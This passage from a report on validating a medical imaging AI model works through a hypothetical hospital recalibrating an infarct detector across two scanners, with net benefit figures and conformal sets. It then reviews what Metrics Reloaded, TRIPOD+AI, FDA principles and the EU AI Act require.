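Scanning the same volunteers on several machines can add a check on the effect of the scanner alone, with the variation between repeat scans on one machine as the target. In a summary of ON-Harmony in the *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026), harmonisation reduced the differences between scanners, but they stayed larger than the differences between repeat scans on one scanner.

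### One imagined hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to use the infarct detector to move urgent scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. The developer adapted the model on data in which half the patients had an infarct, and its probabilities are correct for such a group. At this hospital, one in five patients has an infarct. The hospital's scanner A resembles the developer's machines, but its scanner B makes thicker slices, which hide some small infarcts.

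The hospital collects 500 consecutive past patients from each scanner, all scanned after the developer finished pretraining. Radiologists' final reports provide the labels. The hospital uses 200 patients per scanner for recalibration and 300 for testing. It decides in advance to prioritise any scan with a risk of at least 20%, which means accepting four unnecessary priority readings to catch one infarct early.

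The test gives an AUROC of 0.79 on scanner A and 0.70 on scanner B. With 60 infarcts in each test set, the 95% intervals extend about 0.07 to 0.08 either way, so the gap could be due to chance. The next table shows the results to expect if the gap is real, per 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have an infarct. Net benefit is the number of infarcts prioritised minus a quarter of the false alarms. Prioritising everyone or nobody would give a net benefit of 0 here.

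| Scanner and probabilities | Scans prioritised | Infarcts among them | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 785 | 193 | 44 |
| A, corrected on A | 371 | 143 | 86 |
| B, original | 776 | 184 | 35 |
| B, corrected on A | 341 | 114 | 57 |
| B, corrected on B | 413 | 129 | 58 |

With the original probabilities, more than three-quarters of scans go to the front of the queue, which defeats its purpose. Correction roughly doubles the net benefit on scanner A. On scanner B, a separate correction finds 15 more infarcts than scanner A's correction does, but the extra false alarms cancel almost all of the gain. Recalibration cannot restore information lost to the thicker slices.

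With conformal sets, the same weakness appears as more patients needing a normal reading. Suppose the hospital sets separate cut-offs for infarcts and clear scans on each scanner, each with 90% coverage. About 46% of patients on scanner A would get an undecided answer and need a normal reading, compared with about 60% on scanner B. If the hospital used scanner A's cut-offs on scanner B, the sets would contain the right answer for only about 81% of infarcts.

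The hospital would compare these results with its baselines. If a plain network trained on the 400 recalibration patients did as well, the foundation model would have no advantage there. If the plain network did worse, the hospital could reasonably start with scanner A and keep scanner B's scans in the normal queue. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed a scanner, a protocol or the model. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* proposes updating conformal thresholds continuously for the same reason, but this needs a steady supply of new labels.

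### What current guidance requires

Existing guidance supports most of these steps but requires few of them. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) is a framework for choosing measures in image analysis. Munk and colleagues followed it when they chose AUROC for infarcts, and Dice and a surface distance for tumour outlines. The framework also covers calibration measures for uses that depend on predicted probabilities, so FOMO25 could have added one without departing from it. It does not cover tasks that predict a number, such as brain age. Its guidance includes allowing for cases that are not independent, such as several images of one patient, but sets no minimum number of hospitals.

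TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for papers about clinical prediction models and is closer to the protocol above. Authors should specify how they measured discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness, give intervals, explain the sample size and describe any recalibration. They should also report how performance varied between hospitals, if they examined it. Because the checklist governs what authors report rather than what they test, a study of one hospital can satisfy it.

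In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that training and test data should be independent, and it lists patients, image acquisition and sites as possible sources of dependence. None mentions calibration. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, is relevant to local recalibration because it lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified changes, including changes that differ between sites.

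In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device performs as intended. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Test data must suit the geographical and practical setting where the system will be used, and the instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The articles on data and accuracy do not mention the calibration of probabilities, and the Act's obligations for medical devices have not yet taken effect. A hospital that wants calibration results for sites like its own will probably have to ask the manufacturer for them or run the test itself.
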